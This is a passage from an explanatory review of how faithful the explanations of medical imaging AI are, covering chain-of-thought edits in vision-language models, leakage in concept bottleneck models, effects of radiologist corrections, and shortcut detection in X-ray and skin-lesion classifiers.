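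In the same study, they also asked each model to answer from the image alone, without any reasoning, and compared this with the answer it gave when shown the original reasoning as evidence. The two answers agreed in 89.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 82.0% for MedGemma. So for most questions the model didn't need the reasoning to reach its answer, although contrary reasoning could often change that answer. The thyroid nodule with more TI-RADS points than necessary was a similar case.

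The image also affected the models' answers directly, not only through the text. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the image with a uniform grey picture and kept the edited evidence, MedGemma changed its answer in 68.3% of cases, up from 55.9% with the real image. The real image must have kept some of its answers from changing. LLaVA-Med's rate rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%.

These models are small, and their accuracy is modest. LLaVA-Med answered 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and MedGemma answered 80.8% correctly. No radiologist checked GPT-4o-mini's edits or its labels for the answer each edit implied. Larger models that write several paragraphs before answering could depend on their reasoning more or less than these do.

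Other evidence also suggests that the reasoning has some effect on the answer, though sometimes a harmful one. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that asking for chain of thought often lowered accuracy on questions about medical images, compared with asking for the answer directly. If the model had already settled on its answer before writing the reasoning, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

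### Removing the evidence that a step cites

Editing a model's reasoning tests whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, but testing whether the answer depends on the evidence cited there requires removing that evidence from the input. Afolabi and colleagues did this with their exam questions. Each reasoning step had to include an exact quotation from the question. They replaced that quotation in the question with "REDACTED", ran the model again, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed. Only about a tenth of the steps met that standard, with little difference between the three models.

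An example from the study shows why the figure is hard to interpret. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and the model has to name the disease. One step cites "recurrent bacterial infections". With that phrase redacted, the question still mentions that he has been to hospital several times for bacterial infections. The model could therefore give the same answer however heavily it relied on the infections.

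Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the general point that removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Exam questions contain a lot of redundancy because they usually give several clues to the same disease. Jiang and colleagues found no other clinical study that removed reasoning steps in this way, but only one reviewer screened the literature and kept no complete record of the search.

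Removing steps slightly lowered accuracy for all three models, so the cited evidence helped a little on balance. Afolabi and colleagues also argue that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but the rates they compare come from groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT initially had 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Removals made 5% of the right answers wrong and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, or about five answers made wrong for every two or three corrected. The tenth is best treated as a lower bound on how often the models used what they cited.

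### Reasoning about something the model can't see

Even if the written reasoning determines the answer, it may not be based on the image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) masked the main lesion in 200 photographs of skin. A model that relied on the lesion should have declined to answer. The model tested still made a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and it tended to give a generic explanation that would suit any such tumour. The paper proposes a prompt that makes the model describe the lesion's visible features before it decides. The description can then influence the diagnosis, but since the model diagnosed hidden lesions, it can presumably describe them too.

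*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with mammograms. The researchers asked four open models for a BI-RADS category or a breast density, along with a confidence score and a one-sentence explanation. The models' confidence did not fall when an unrelated photograph or a blank picture replaced the mammogram.

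The training data can encourage this habit. *DermoGPT* (2026) describes a model for skin diseases and includes the prompt used to generate its examples of reasoning. The prompt contains the confirmed diagnosis and an instruction to explain step by step how the image leads to it. A model trained on such examples writes its reasoning before its answer, so the answer may depend on the reasoning. But the model learns how to make a convincing case for a known diagnosis, and the examples contain little evidence against that diagnosis.

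### Filling in a template before answering

Making the model go through published criteria one by one before it answers gives its reasoning a fixed form, and a radiologist can check each entry. But the model still computes its answer, *y* = *h*(*x*, *c*), from both the input *x* and the completed form *c*. The form is a bottleneck only if the last step has no access to *x*.

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) includes a prompt for prostate MRI reports that sets out the scoring tables of PI-RADS, which rates lesions from 1 to 5 by the likelihood of clinically significant cancer. In the outer zone of the prostate, the score on diffusion-weighted images normally decides the category, but a 3 becomes a 4 if the images taken with contrast dye are positive. A few lines of code could apply that rule without error, but a model given the rule in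 a prompt can still record a 3 and a positive result and then answer 3. The prompt also asks the model to give the category before the justification.

*MammoWise* (2026) uses a template with the steps in the better order: the model writes down the abnormalities in each view of each breast, then assigns a BI-RADS score, then calls the case healthy, benign or suspicious. Without further training, the models it tested on a public set of mammograms had a recall for BI-RADS categories of only 0.10 to 0.29 (1 would mean finding every case in each category). The template didn't ensure correct scores, but low recall doesn't show whether the scores followed from the findings.

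Training a model to fill in a template makes its answer depend more on what it writes, but not fully. In *Bilateral Evidence Selection and Reasoning for Mammography Vision–Language Models*, Zhou, Arefan and Wu (2026) trained a model to fill in the shape and margin of a mass, write a brief explanation and then give a diagnosis. In one of their examples, the model correctly described the shape as irregular, which is a suspicious sign, but then called the mass benign. After further training, it called the same mass malignant from the same image data.

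The further training rewarded the diagnosis (50%), attributes such as shape and margin (30%) and the type of lesion (20%) separately, and gave no reward for a correct explanation. A model can therefore receive half the reward for a correct diagnosis that contradicts every entry above it.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the model a bonus during training for using the opposite breast as a comparison. They held the model's own shape and margin entries fixed, scrambled the image of the opposite breast, and measured how much support for the correct diagnosis fell. A larger fall earned a larger bonus, up to a limit. Comparing the breasts makes clinical sense because asymmetry can be a sign of cancer. But the template has no entry for asymmetry, so the training rewarded the model for basing its diagnosis on something the template leaves out. In a bottleneck, the diagnosis would depend only on the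 recorded findings, so it would not change while they were held fixed.

Agreement between the findings and the category also does not show that one produced the other. In Nam and colleagues' study the two usually agreed, but on BI-RADS both were wrong in 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. The correct category for one mammogram was 0, which means the patient needs more imaging. InternVL described the breast as normal but answered 0, so it scored a point for an answer that contradicted its description. MedGemma also described the breast as normal and answered 1 (negative), which matched its description but received no point.

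Such contradictions are hard to rule out with BI-RADS because it has no formula for deriving a category from findings. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) includes a version of the ultrasound guideline written for language models. This version marks an irregular shape as suspicious and calls for an upgrade to category 4 or 5 "depending on context", so a model could cite that line in support of either category.

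### Letting code compute the category

Where the published rules are explicit, developers can have ordinary code apply them instead of the language model. *Improving O-RADS Risk Stratification from Ultrasound Reports* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with O-RADS, the counterpart of TI-RADS for masses on or near the ovary. It compared three methods, using eight language models and written ultrasound reports on 390 masses. In the first, the model assigned the category without the rules in its prompt. In the second, the prompt included the full O-RADS rules. In the third, the model only extracted 17 features from the report, such as solid parts and blood flow, and ordinary code applied the rules to them.

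| Method | Accuracy across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Model assigns the category, no rules supplied | 65.6–92.8% |
| Model assigns the category, rules in the prompt | 82.6–95.9% |
| Model extracts the features, code assigns the category | 95.6–99.2% |

The categories in the original reports were right 87.7% of the time. Claude Fable 5 gained most visibly from the switch to code, rising from 82.6% with the rules in the prompt to 95.6% with code. It was the weakest model in both cases.

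The third method is a bottleneck whose first part is a language model, and its mistakes are easy to trace. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got three masses wrong. It reported features of a normal cyst that weren't there in one, missed an irregular shape in another and missed signs of fluid in the abdomen in the third. If a doctor had corrected any of those entries, the code would have assigned a new category, whereas correcting a chain of thought may not change the model's answer.

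The comparison doesn't quite settle the question about templates, because in the second method the models gave the category directly, without first filling in the 17 features. A fourth method, with the model filling in the features and then assigning the category itself, would have shown how much of the gain came from filling in the features and how much from the code. Experts also determined the correct answers by applying the same O-RADS rules to the same reports, which favours code that applies those rules exactly.

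The bigger limitation is that the models worked from text in which a clinician had already described the mass. Gemini extracted the features from this text with 98.9% accuracy, and no model in the earlier comparisons came close to that when it had to find them in an image. *Reading the Mask* (2026) shows the same weakness when software supplies the description. The software measures BI-RADS descriptors from outlines of tumours on breast MRI, and a language model turns the measurements into prose without seeing the image. The prose matched the measurements 99.98% of the time. But agreement on the descriptors fell from 0.83 where the outline was good to 0.55 where it had missed the tumour, even though the prose was equally fluent in both cases.

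## Does the diagnosis really depend on the stated criteria?

Code that assigns an O-RADS category receives only a list of features, so no other property of the mass can affect the result. A concept bottleneck for images has the same layout, but its first part usually passes the findings to the second as numbers with many decimal places. Those decimals can carry information unrelated to the finding, a problem called leakage.

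### Leakage in the second decimal

Suppose a model for thyroid ultrasound estimates the probability that a nodule has an irregular margin. Its training images include 200 nodules with irregular margins, 100 from a cancer centre's scanner and 100 from a screening clinic's. Of these, 90 of the cancer centre's nodules and 30 of the clinic's are malignant. If the model's last step receives only the fact that the margin is irregular, it does best by labelling all 200 malignant, which is right for 120 (60%).

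Training can find a more accurate solution if the network can recognise the scanner, perhaps from the texture of the image noise. The first part then outputs 0.83 for an irregular margin from the cancer centre and 0.81 for one from the clinic, and the last step magnifies the difference:

$$P(\text{malignant})=\sigma\big(200\,(c-0.82)\big)$$

Here *c* is the value for the margin and σ is the logistic function. A value of 0.83 gives an 88% chance of malignancy, and a value of 0.81 gives 12%. So the model labels the cancer centre's nodules malignant and the clinic's benign, and it is right for 160 of the 200 (90 + 70), or 80%.

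The explanation is as readable as before, but it gives a false account of the diagnosis. The radiologist sees "irregular margin, 0.83" next to "malignant", and the margin is irregular, but the model would have classified a nodule with exactly the same margin as benign if the clinic had scanned it. The extra accuracy would also disappear at a hospital where the choice of scanner is unrelated to cancer.

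Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage through mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A finding leaks if its predicted value $\hat c$ carries more information about the diagnosis *y* than the true finding *c* does:

$$I(\hat c;\,y)>I(c;\,y)$$

The true finding is "irregular" for all 200 nodules, so it gives no information about which ones are malignant. The model's value for that finding, however, removes 0.30 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about malignancy. Parisini and colleagues also count it as leakage when the value for one finding carries extra information about another finding.

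They illustrate this with a simulation that has two yes-or-no findings and a diagnosis that is positive if either is present. When training gave the findings little weight, the model's values for one finding were distributed more like the diagnosis than like the finding itself.

An incomplete list of findings makes leakage more likely. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy slide, using findings such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the slide contains a hint of spread, the value for the grade may encode it. A pathologist who corrects the grade would then unknowingly also change the model's estimate of spread.

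### Hard findings, soft findings and unnamed channels

The table compares three designs on one of the clinic's nodules. In each design, the radiologist checks the margin, agrees that it is irregular and sets the finding to a definite "yes".

| Design | What reaches the last step | Diagnosis | Diagnosis after the radiologist's "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard finding | 1 | Malignant | Malignant |
| Soft finding | 0.81 | Benign | Malignant |
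| Hard finding and an unnamed channel | 1, plus a signal for the scanner | Benign | Benign |

When the radiologist confirms the soft finding, the predicted chance of malignancy jumps from 12% to almost 100%, even though the radiologist agrees with the model about the finding. This happens because replacing 0.81 with 1 erases the information about the scanner. The new diagnosis is wrong for 70 of the clinic's 100 nodules.

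The hard finding avoids this but loses the 20 points of accuracy. Parisini and colleagues state that hard models have no leakage by definition, but their definition requires both rounding the findings and training the part that predicts them without access to the diagnosis. Otherwise, that part could learn to output "smooth" for some of the clinic's irregular nodules, and the ones and zeros would carry information about the scanner, though a radiologist could at least see that the finding was wrong.

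The unnamed channel preserves the model's accuracy and keeps unrelated information out of the margin value, but nothing on the screen explains why the model classified this nodule as benign.

Concept embedding models combine features of the soft finding and the unnamed channel. For every image, they compute two lists of numbers per finding, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blend them according to the finding's probability. When someone corrects a finding, the model uses only the list that matches the correction. Either list can also hold a lot of information besides the finding.

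### How much information leaks

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the design is at fault. Training rewards each value for predicting its finding but does not penalise it for encoding other information. In principle, the value for a single finding could encode the whole image.

To measure leakage, they left some known properties of the images off the list of findings. They then tested how much better a classifier guessed those properties when given the model's internal values in addition to the true findings. The leakage score is the share of the uncertainty about a property that the internal values removed.

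| Model | Leakage, coloured shapes | Accuracy, coloured shapes | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Soft concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8% | 100% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The coloured shapes are computer-generated scenes in which the models had to name the shape. The floor and wall colours helped to predict the shape but were not on the list of findings. The listed findings were weak predictors by themselves, so accuracy collapsed once the colours could no longer leak. The soft bottleneck also carried information about orientation (20.6%), which didn't help with the task. Similarly, a scanner's characteristics could end up in a finding's value even if they didn't help the diagnosis.

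The last row shows the remedy that Almudévar and colleagues propose. It adds a penalty to the training loss that pulls each value toward a fixed target:

$$\gamma\sum_j\,(z_j-t_j)^2$$

Here $z_j$ is the value for finding *j*, $t_j$ is 3 if the finding is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the thyroid example, the penalty would pull the values for both scanners toward the same number. The penalty worked less well on photographs than on the artificial scenes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

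A hospital could measure leakage this way only for properties it already suspects, such as the scanner, because the test needs labels for them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, but they tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used for the estimate.

Very little of this evidence comes from medicine. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs. The most popular medical collection, a set of skin images, appeared in 15, and they rate its labels as noisy and subjective. *Certified, Not Explained* reports a fairly reassuring check on lung nodules, in which the model's representation of each finding predicted the other findings about as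 well as expected from the correlations in the radiologists' ratings. That result doesn't cover leakage about the diagnosis itself.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that not all leakage is a fault. Lists of findings are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy. Such a model was right 47.6% of the time when it had only 22 attributes to distinguish 200 bird species. A model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time, and it predicted the attributes about equally well (AUROC 0.937, compared with 0.939).

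The larger model also used the attributes in much the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two training runs of the model without leakage shared an average of 4.5.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies what the findings lack and stays separate from the part of each value that a correction overwrites. Leakage does not automatically meet these conditions, and some leaky models in the paper hardly improved when they received correct findings. The problem disappeared in these experiments when the training loss included a penalty for errors made with all the findings set to their true values. Without that penalty, the model with 500 unnamed values shared only 2.0 of its top five inputs with the model without leakage.

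Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding a value to hold the unlisted information so that the named values don't carry it. This resembles the design that Espinosa Zarlenga tested. The two papers disagree mainly about the lost accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider the drop a drawback, since it indicates that the model relies less on unlisted information. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to choose the less accurate model when neither model can fully explain the answer.

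In diagnosis, the kind of information that leaks matters a great deal. It could reflect a sign of cancer that no criterion covers, or it could reflect which scanner was used, and accuracy on images from the same hospitals can't distinguish the two. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because all deep networks are prone to them. That is true, but a model that reports criteria can show a radiologist a shortcut labelled as an irregular margin, which an ordinary network does not do.

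The 26-point gap on birds is also a poor guide to medicine, where the better-designed models built on findings typically lost no more than about three points. The extra information doesn't have to be inside a named finding. It could be a separate input with its own label, like the mammogram risk score.

### What a restricted path guarantees

Designers can restrict the routes by which information from the image reaches the diagnosis. TRACE, which judges from pairs of MRI scans how a brain tumour has responded to treatment, is an example. Tarek and colleagues state its guarantee as a proposition:

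$$\hat y\perp x\mid(c,\,d,\,m)$$

The scans *x* have no further influence on the answer $\hat y$ given the predicted measurements *c*, the changes *d* that formulas calculate from them, and the additional data *m* (the time between the scans and an indicator for new tumours).

The guarantee rules out a route around the bottleneck, but it does not limit what information passes through it. Tarek and colleagues caution that the lists of numbers representing the measurements "may carry residual information beyond the scalar concept value". Two pairs of scans with identical displayed measurements could therefore get different answers. The calculated changes don't have this weakness, because each is a single number from a fixed formula.

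Tarek and colleagues applied the RANO thresholds directly to the true measurements and got an F1 score of 0.346, while TRACE, which has to estimate the measurements, scored 0.477. The rules missed 41% of the tumours that had progressed and all 26 complete responses. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the experts who assigned the labels also considered factors such as steroid treatment and the patient's condition. TRACE receives neither, so it may have scored higher because its trained last step found thresholds that fit the labels better, or because the lists carry other information from the scans. The comparison can't show which.

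The time between scans also influenced the output, probably because of how this dataset was collected. Because that interval is a named input, Tarek and colleagues could measure its effect and warn others to check it on new data. Information inside the lists is much harder to notice.

Even an exact guarantee that a prediction doesn't depend on certain parts of an image may explain very little. The lung-nodule model in *Certified, Not Explained* switches off about two-thirds of the patches in each CT image. For a given selection of patches, the prediction provably can't depend on the ones that are off. In tests on 15 trained models, changing those patches had exactly zero effect on the prediction.

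The image itself determines which patches the model switches on. In a test on an earlier version of the model, the study replaced the switched-off patches with air and let the model select again. Every one of those patches switched back on. The maps of active patches also failed a label-shuffling test, because maps from a model trained on shuffled labels were as similar to the real ones as the maps from two properly trained models were to each other. The maps therefore show what the prediction could have depended on, but hardly anything about how the model recognises cancer.

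### Correction as a test of dependence

Correcting the stated findings while leaving the image unchanged is a practical way to test whether the diagnosis depends on those findings. If it does, replacing wrong findings with right ones should usually improve the diagnosis.

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, measure the improvement with the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct diagnosis. A probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and lower probabilities have higher losses. Harm is the average increase in loss from corrections that made the prediction worse, and useful gain is the average decrease from those that made it better. Both are averages over all corrections, so

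$$\text{loss after}=\text{loss before}+\text{harm}-\text{gain}$$

Suppose a radiologist corrects one finding in each of two patients. One has cancer, and the correction raises the model's probability of cancer from 40% to 70%, so the loss falls from 0.916 to 0.357. The other has a benign mass, and the correction lowers the probability of "benign" from 80% to 60%, so the loss rises from 0.223 to 0.511. A less responsive model starts from the same predictions, but the corrections move the probability of cancer only to 50% and the probability of "benign" only to 75%.

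| Average over both patients | Loss before | Harm | Gain | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive model | 0.570 | 0.144 | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Less responsive model | 0.570 | 0.032 | 0.112 | 0.490 |

The less responsive model causes less than a quarter of the harm, but its corrected predictions are worse. A model that ignored every correction would cause no harm, and its diagnosis would not depend on the findings.

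### Corrections in breast ultrasound

Lai and colleagues tested this on three collections of breast ultrasound images, one private and two public (BUSI647 and BUS-BRA). Two specialists who did not know the diagnosis independently described each mass in BI-RADS terms, covering its shape, margin, orientation, echo pattern, posterior features (the brightness behind the mass) and calcifications. A senior colleague settled their disagreements.

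The researchers trained concept embedding models to minimise either the average loss over the possible corrections to each image or the loss for the worst possible correction. They trained both versions on each of the three collections and every combination of them, then tested on each one, which gave 21 comparisons. They gave both versions the same starting prediction to isolate the response to corrections. The table shows the results for models trained and tested on the same collection.

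| Collection | Harm, average-case training | Harm, worst-case training | Gain, average-case training | Gain, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| BUSI647 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.113 | 0.074 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.101 | 0.062 | 0.219 | 0.146 |

Worst-case training reduced the harm, as intended, but it reduced the useful gain by more. This happened in all 21 comparisons, so the corrected predictions were always worse than with average-case training. For one typical benign mass, correcting the shape or the margin helped the worst-case version about half as much as the average-case version. Correcting the calcifications made both versions' predictions worse by a similar amount, even though the new value was right.

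Gain exceeded harm in every row of the table, so the diagnosis depended on the findings to some extent, mostly in a helpful way. But a developer who compared the versions only by harm would often choose the less useful one. On BUS-BRA, with two findings corrected per case, the version chosen this way fixed fewer wrong diagnoses than the other, with a difference of 2.6 to 3.4% of all cases depending on the type of last step.

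The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are not 21 independent confirmations. The only independent test, on 146 reserved cases from BUS-BRA, gave a result in the same direction but was not conclusive. The comparisons also use a shared starting prediction, so they test responses to corrections rather than complete models. Before any correction, the worst-case versions separated benign from malignant masses slightly better on all three collections.

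Skirzyński and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares the corrected model with an ordinary one that predicts the diagnosis directly from the image. If corrections raise a model's accuracy from 78% to 86%, but the ordinary model already reaches 88%, the corrected model is still two points less accurate despite the radiologist's extra work.

### Correcting only some of the findings

Radiologists rarely have time to check every finding, and correcting only some of the wrong ones can be worse than correcting none. In the earlier example, a brain tumour has grown from 10 to 13 cm³, or 30%, which is too little to count as progression. The model overestimates both volumes, as 14 and 18.2 cm³, but the calculated growth is still 30%. If a radiologist corrects only the earlier volume, the calculated growth becomes 82% and the model classifies the tumour as having progressed. Correcting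 both volumes brings the growth back to 30%.

A correction can do harm without any leakage if it removes one of two errors that had cancelled each other out. A harmful correction is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the findings carry hidden information.

TRACE shows the effect on real scans. When Tarek and colleagues replaced predicted values with true ones in random order, the F1 score fell below its starting level after more than two replacements. They attribute this to contradictions between corrected and uncorrected values. Replacing the most influential values first gave an average F1 of 0.576 over one to eight replacements, compared with 0.392 for the random order. However, they chose that order by measuring which replacements helped most on the same scans, which a radiologist with a new patient can't do. In one patient whose tumour had progressed, the model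 had predicted a complete response, and correcting two volumes changed the prediction to progression.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the conditions for benign leakage are not enough to make corrections safe in models with an unnamed channel. Even if a model meets one condition exactly and comes as close as desired to meeting the other, correcting its findings can increase the error by any amount.

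The last step is trained on combinations of predicted findings and unnamed values. Correcting the findings leaves the unnamed values unchanged, which may create a combination that never occurred in training. In simulations and bird photographs, corrections tended to do more harm when the list of findings left out more of the relevant information.

In the bird experiment, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different lists of 50 attributes, using the training term that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 attributes improved the predictions on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections.

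That percentage overstates the problem because it counts even minute increases in loss. The largest increase averaged 0.0054, less than 1% of the uncorrected loss of 0.739 that Lai and colleagues report for similar bird models. The drop in TRACE's F1 score is more worrying for medicine, although it comes from a single small collection.

Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every correction that increased the loss, and the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%. Lai and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the penalty also made the predictions before any correction worse for all 80 lists. Harm is measured relative to these uncorrected predictions, so making them worse makes corrections look safer.

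### Misread findings

A model with no leakage can still give the wrong diagnosis if it misreads the findings. If it gets each of the five TI-RADS features right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five will be right for only 59% of nodules. Some errors won't change the TI-RADS level, but a radiologist has to check every feature to find out. Where experts disagree about a finding, it may be unclear whether the model has made a mistake.

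The ultrasound models that Lai and colleagues trained were much worse than that. On BUS-BRA, they described the margin correctly in 27% of cases, while always giving the most common description would have been right in 60%. The same strategy would also have beaten them on the other five findings. The drop in performance from worst-case training came from cases in which the models had misread many of the findings. When they had about 88% of the findings right, the two versions did not clearly differ.

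Yet the models were often good at detecting cancer. On BUSI647, the AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 for individual findings but was about 0.87 for malignancy. Findings predicted this poorly can hardly account for the diagnosis. Lai and colleagues did not measure leakage, but the lists of numbers that accompany each finding in a concept embedding model probably carried much of the missing information. The specialists' margin descriptions alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for malignancy, so a model that read the margin correctly could have done almost as well.

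Even without a special measure of leakage, developers can check whether a model diagnoses much better than its stated findings would allow. If it does, those findings are not the full reason for its answers.

### Prototype matches that look wrong

Prototype models can also fail by making matches that are faithful but not plausible. IAIA-BL, the mammography model that compares the edge of a mass with stored patches, might match part of the edge to a patch that a radiologist finds quite unlike it. In its successor, prototypes for indistinct margins often matched healthy tissue outside the mass. Such matches are still faithful because their similarity scores enter the diagnosis.

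The malignancy formula shows how much the match affects the predicted probability of cancer, even though the display doesn't show what the two patches have in common. The mass in the earlier example had a spiculated-margin score of 10, a malignancy score of 270 and a 76% probability of cancer. If the doubtful match supplied 3 of those 10 points, removing it would lower the malignancy score by 18 and the probability to 73%. Removing all 10 points would lower the probability to 63%.

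A radiologist who rejects IAIA-BL's match can also overrule its margin scores, because the margin is a named finding. In models that link image patches directly to a disease, the radiologist can discard a match but has no finding to correct.

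## How can explanations be used to find faults in a model?

A single strange heatmap is weak evidence of a fault, but if the same oddity recurs across hundreds of cases, developers can test whether the model has one. With many cases, developers, hospitals and regulators can also compare explanations across scanners and patient groups.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported AI systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. The positive images were 408 X-rays from a public collection, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and the negative images came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would separate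 positive from negative cases perfectly.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish hospital system. Heatmaps suggested why, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and laterality markers (letters that show the patient's left or right side). The researchers then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed markers too.

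The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing images. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image and lowered them for the positive one. These changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds, so the networks were responding to the patient's position.

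Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut of this kind. The networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex, and could still do so at new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network that relies on sex keeps its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

### A planted bias

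Nicolson and colleagues tested TextCAVs, their method for measuring a model's sensitivity to a written description, by creating a shortcut in the training data. They took a set of chest X-rays and removed every patient who had atelectasis (collapse of all or part of a lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that atelectasis always came with a device in the remaining training images. They trained one model on this biased set and another on the standard one, then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by how strongly each would raise the score for atelectasis.

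| Result for atelectasis | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences that referred to support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Top 50 sentences that related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| AUROC on ordinary test images | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUROC on test images with the same bias | – | 0.81 |

The last row shows how accuracy can hide such a fault. A developer who tested the model on images from the same source as the training images would have seen a score of 0.81 and been satisfied with it.

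The 13 sentences for the standard model are harder to interpret. Patients ill enough to have atelectasis often also have tubes, so the standard model may have learned a weaker form of the same shortcut. Nicolson and colleagues suggest two other causes: imperfect translation from text into the model's internal values, and noise in the gradients. A developer with only one model would have no second figure to compare with, and would need to edit some X-rays to find out whether the model had learned the shortcut.

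### Known and unknown faults

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people find a fault when, unlike Nicolson and colleagues, they don't know which fault to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To make a faulty model, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

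Heatmaps from a faulty model generally highlighted the tag when the image contained one. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps from faulty and normal models were not very similar. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical. But an engineer who has only the faulty model can't make that comparison, and an unusual map of an untagged hand contains no sign that tags are the problem.

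The heatmaps also raised false alarms. Maps from normal models highlighted the tag too, although adding it hardly changed those models' predictions. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to a named concept, raised fewer false alarms, but it can only test concepts somebody has thought of.

Explanations make a fault much easier to find when the engineer already knows what to look for. The engineer can choose images that contain the suspected signal, test the right concept, and compare the results with and without that signal. When the fault is unknown, the engineer has to notice something odd without knowing which images would show it.

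Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The table gives the median answers for faulty models, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Not told about possible faults | Told about possible faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
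| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. The explanations made the others more cautious, but a rating of 3 is unlikely to keep a model out of use. Participants who saw influential training images also gave normal models a 3, so that explanation didn't help them distinguish faulty models from normal ones. The participants were judging dog photographs, so the results are weak evidence about radiologists.

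A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. TextCAVs offers some support for this. In a competition, Nicolson and colleagues used it to identify all four faults that the organisers had secretly planted in a classifier of everyday photographs. The method is also quick enough for a tester to try many guesses.

### Searching without a suspicion

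Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, took this further by testing tens of thousands of concepts at once, drawn from the 20,000 most common English words and a set of medical terms. A separate model scores how well each image matches each word. Much like TCAV, the method then tests how sensitive the audited model's answer "malignant" is to each word. With so many words, some would appear important by chance, so the researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of words, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000 words.

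The researchers applied the method to OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, using photographs of skin lesions. Two of the concepts that raised the predicted probability of cancer were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The photographs that best matched these concepts instead showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. When the researchers drew ink dots on computer-generated pictures of skin, the predicted probability of malignancy rose. The dots had this effect on darker skin whether or not the prompt contained example cases, but on lighter skin only when it contained none.

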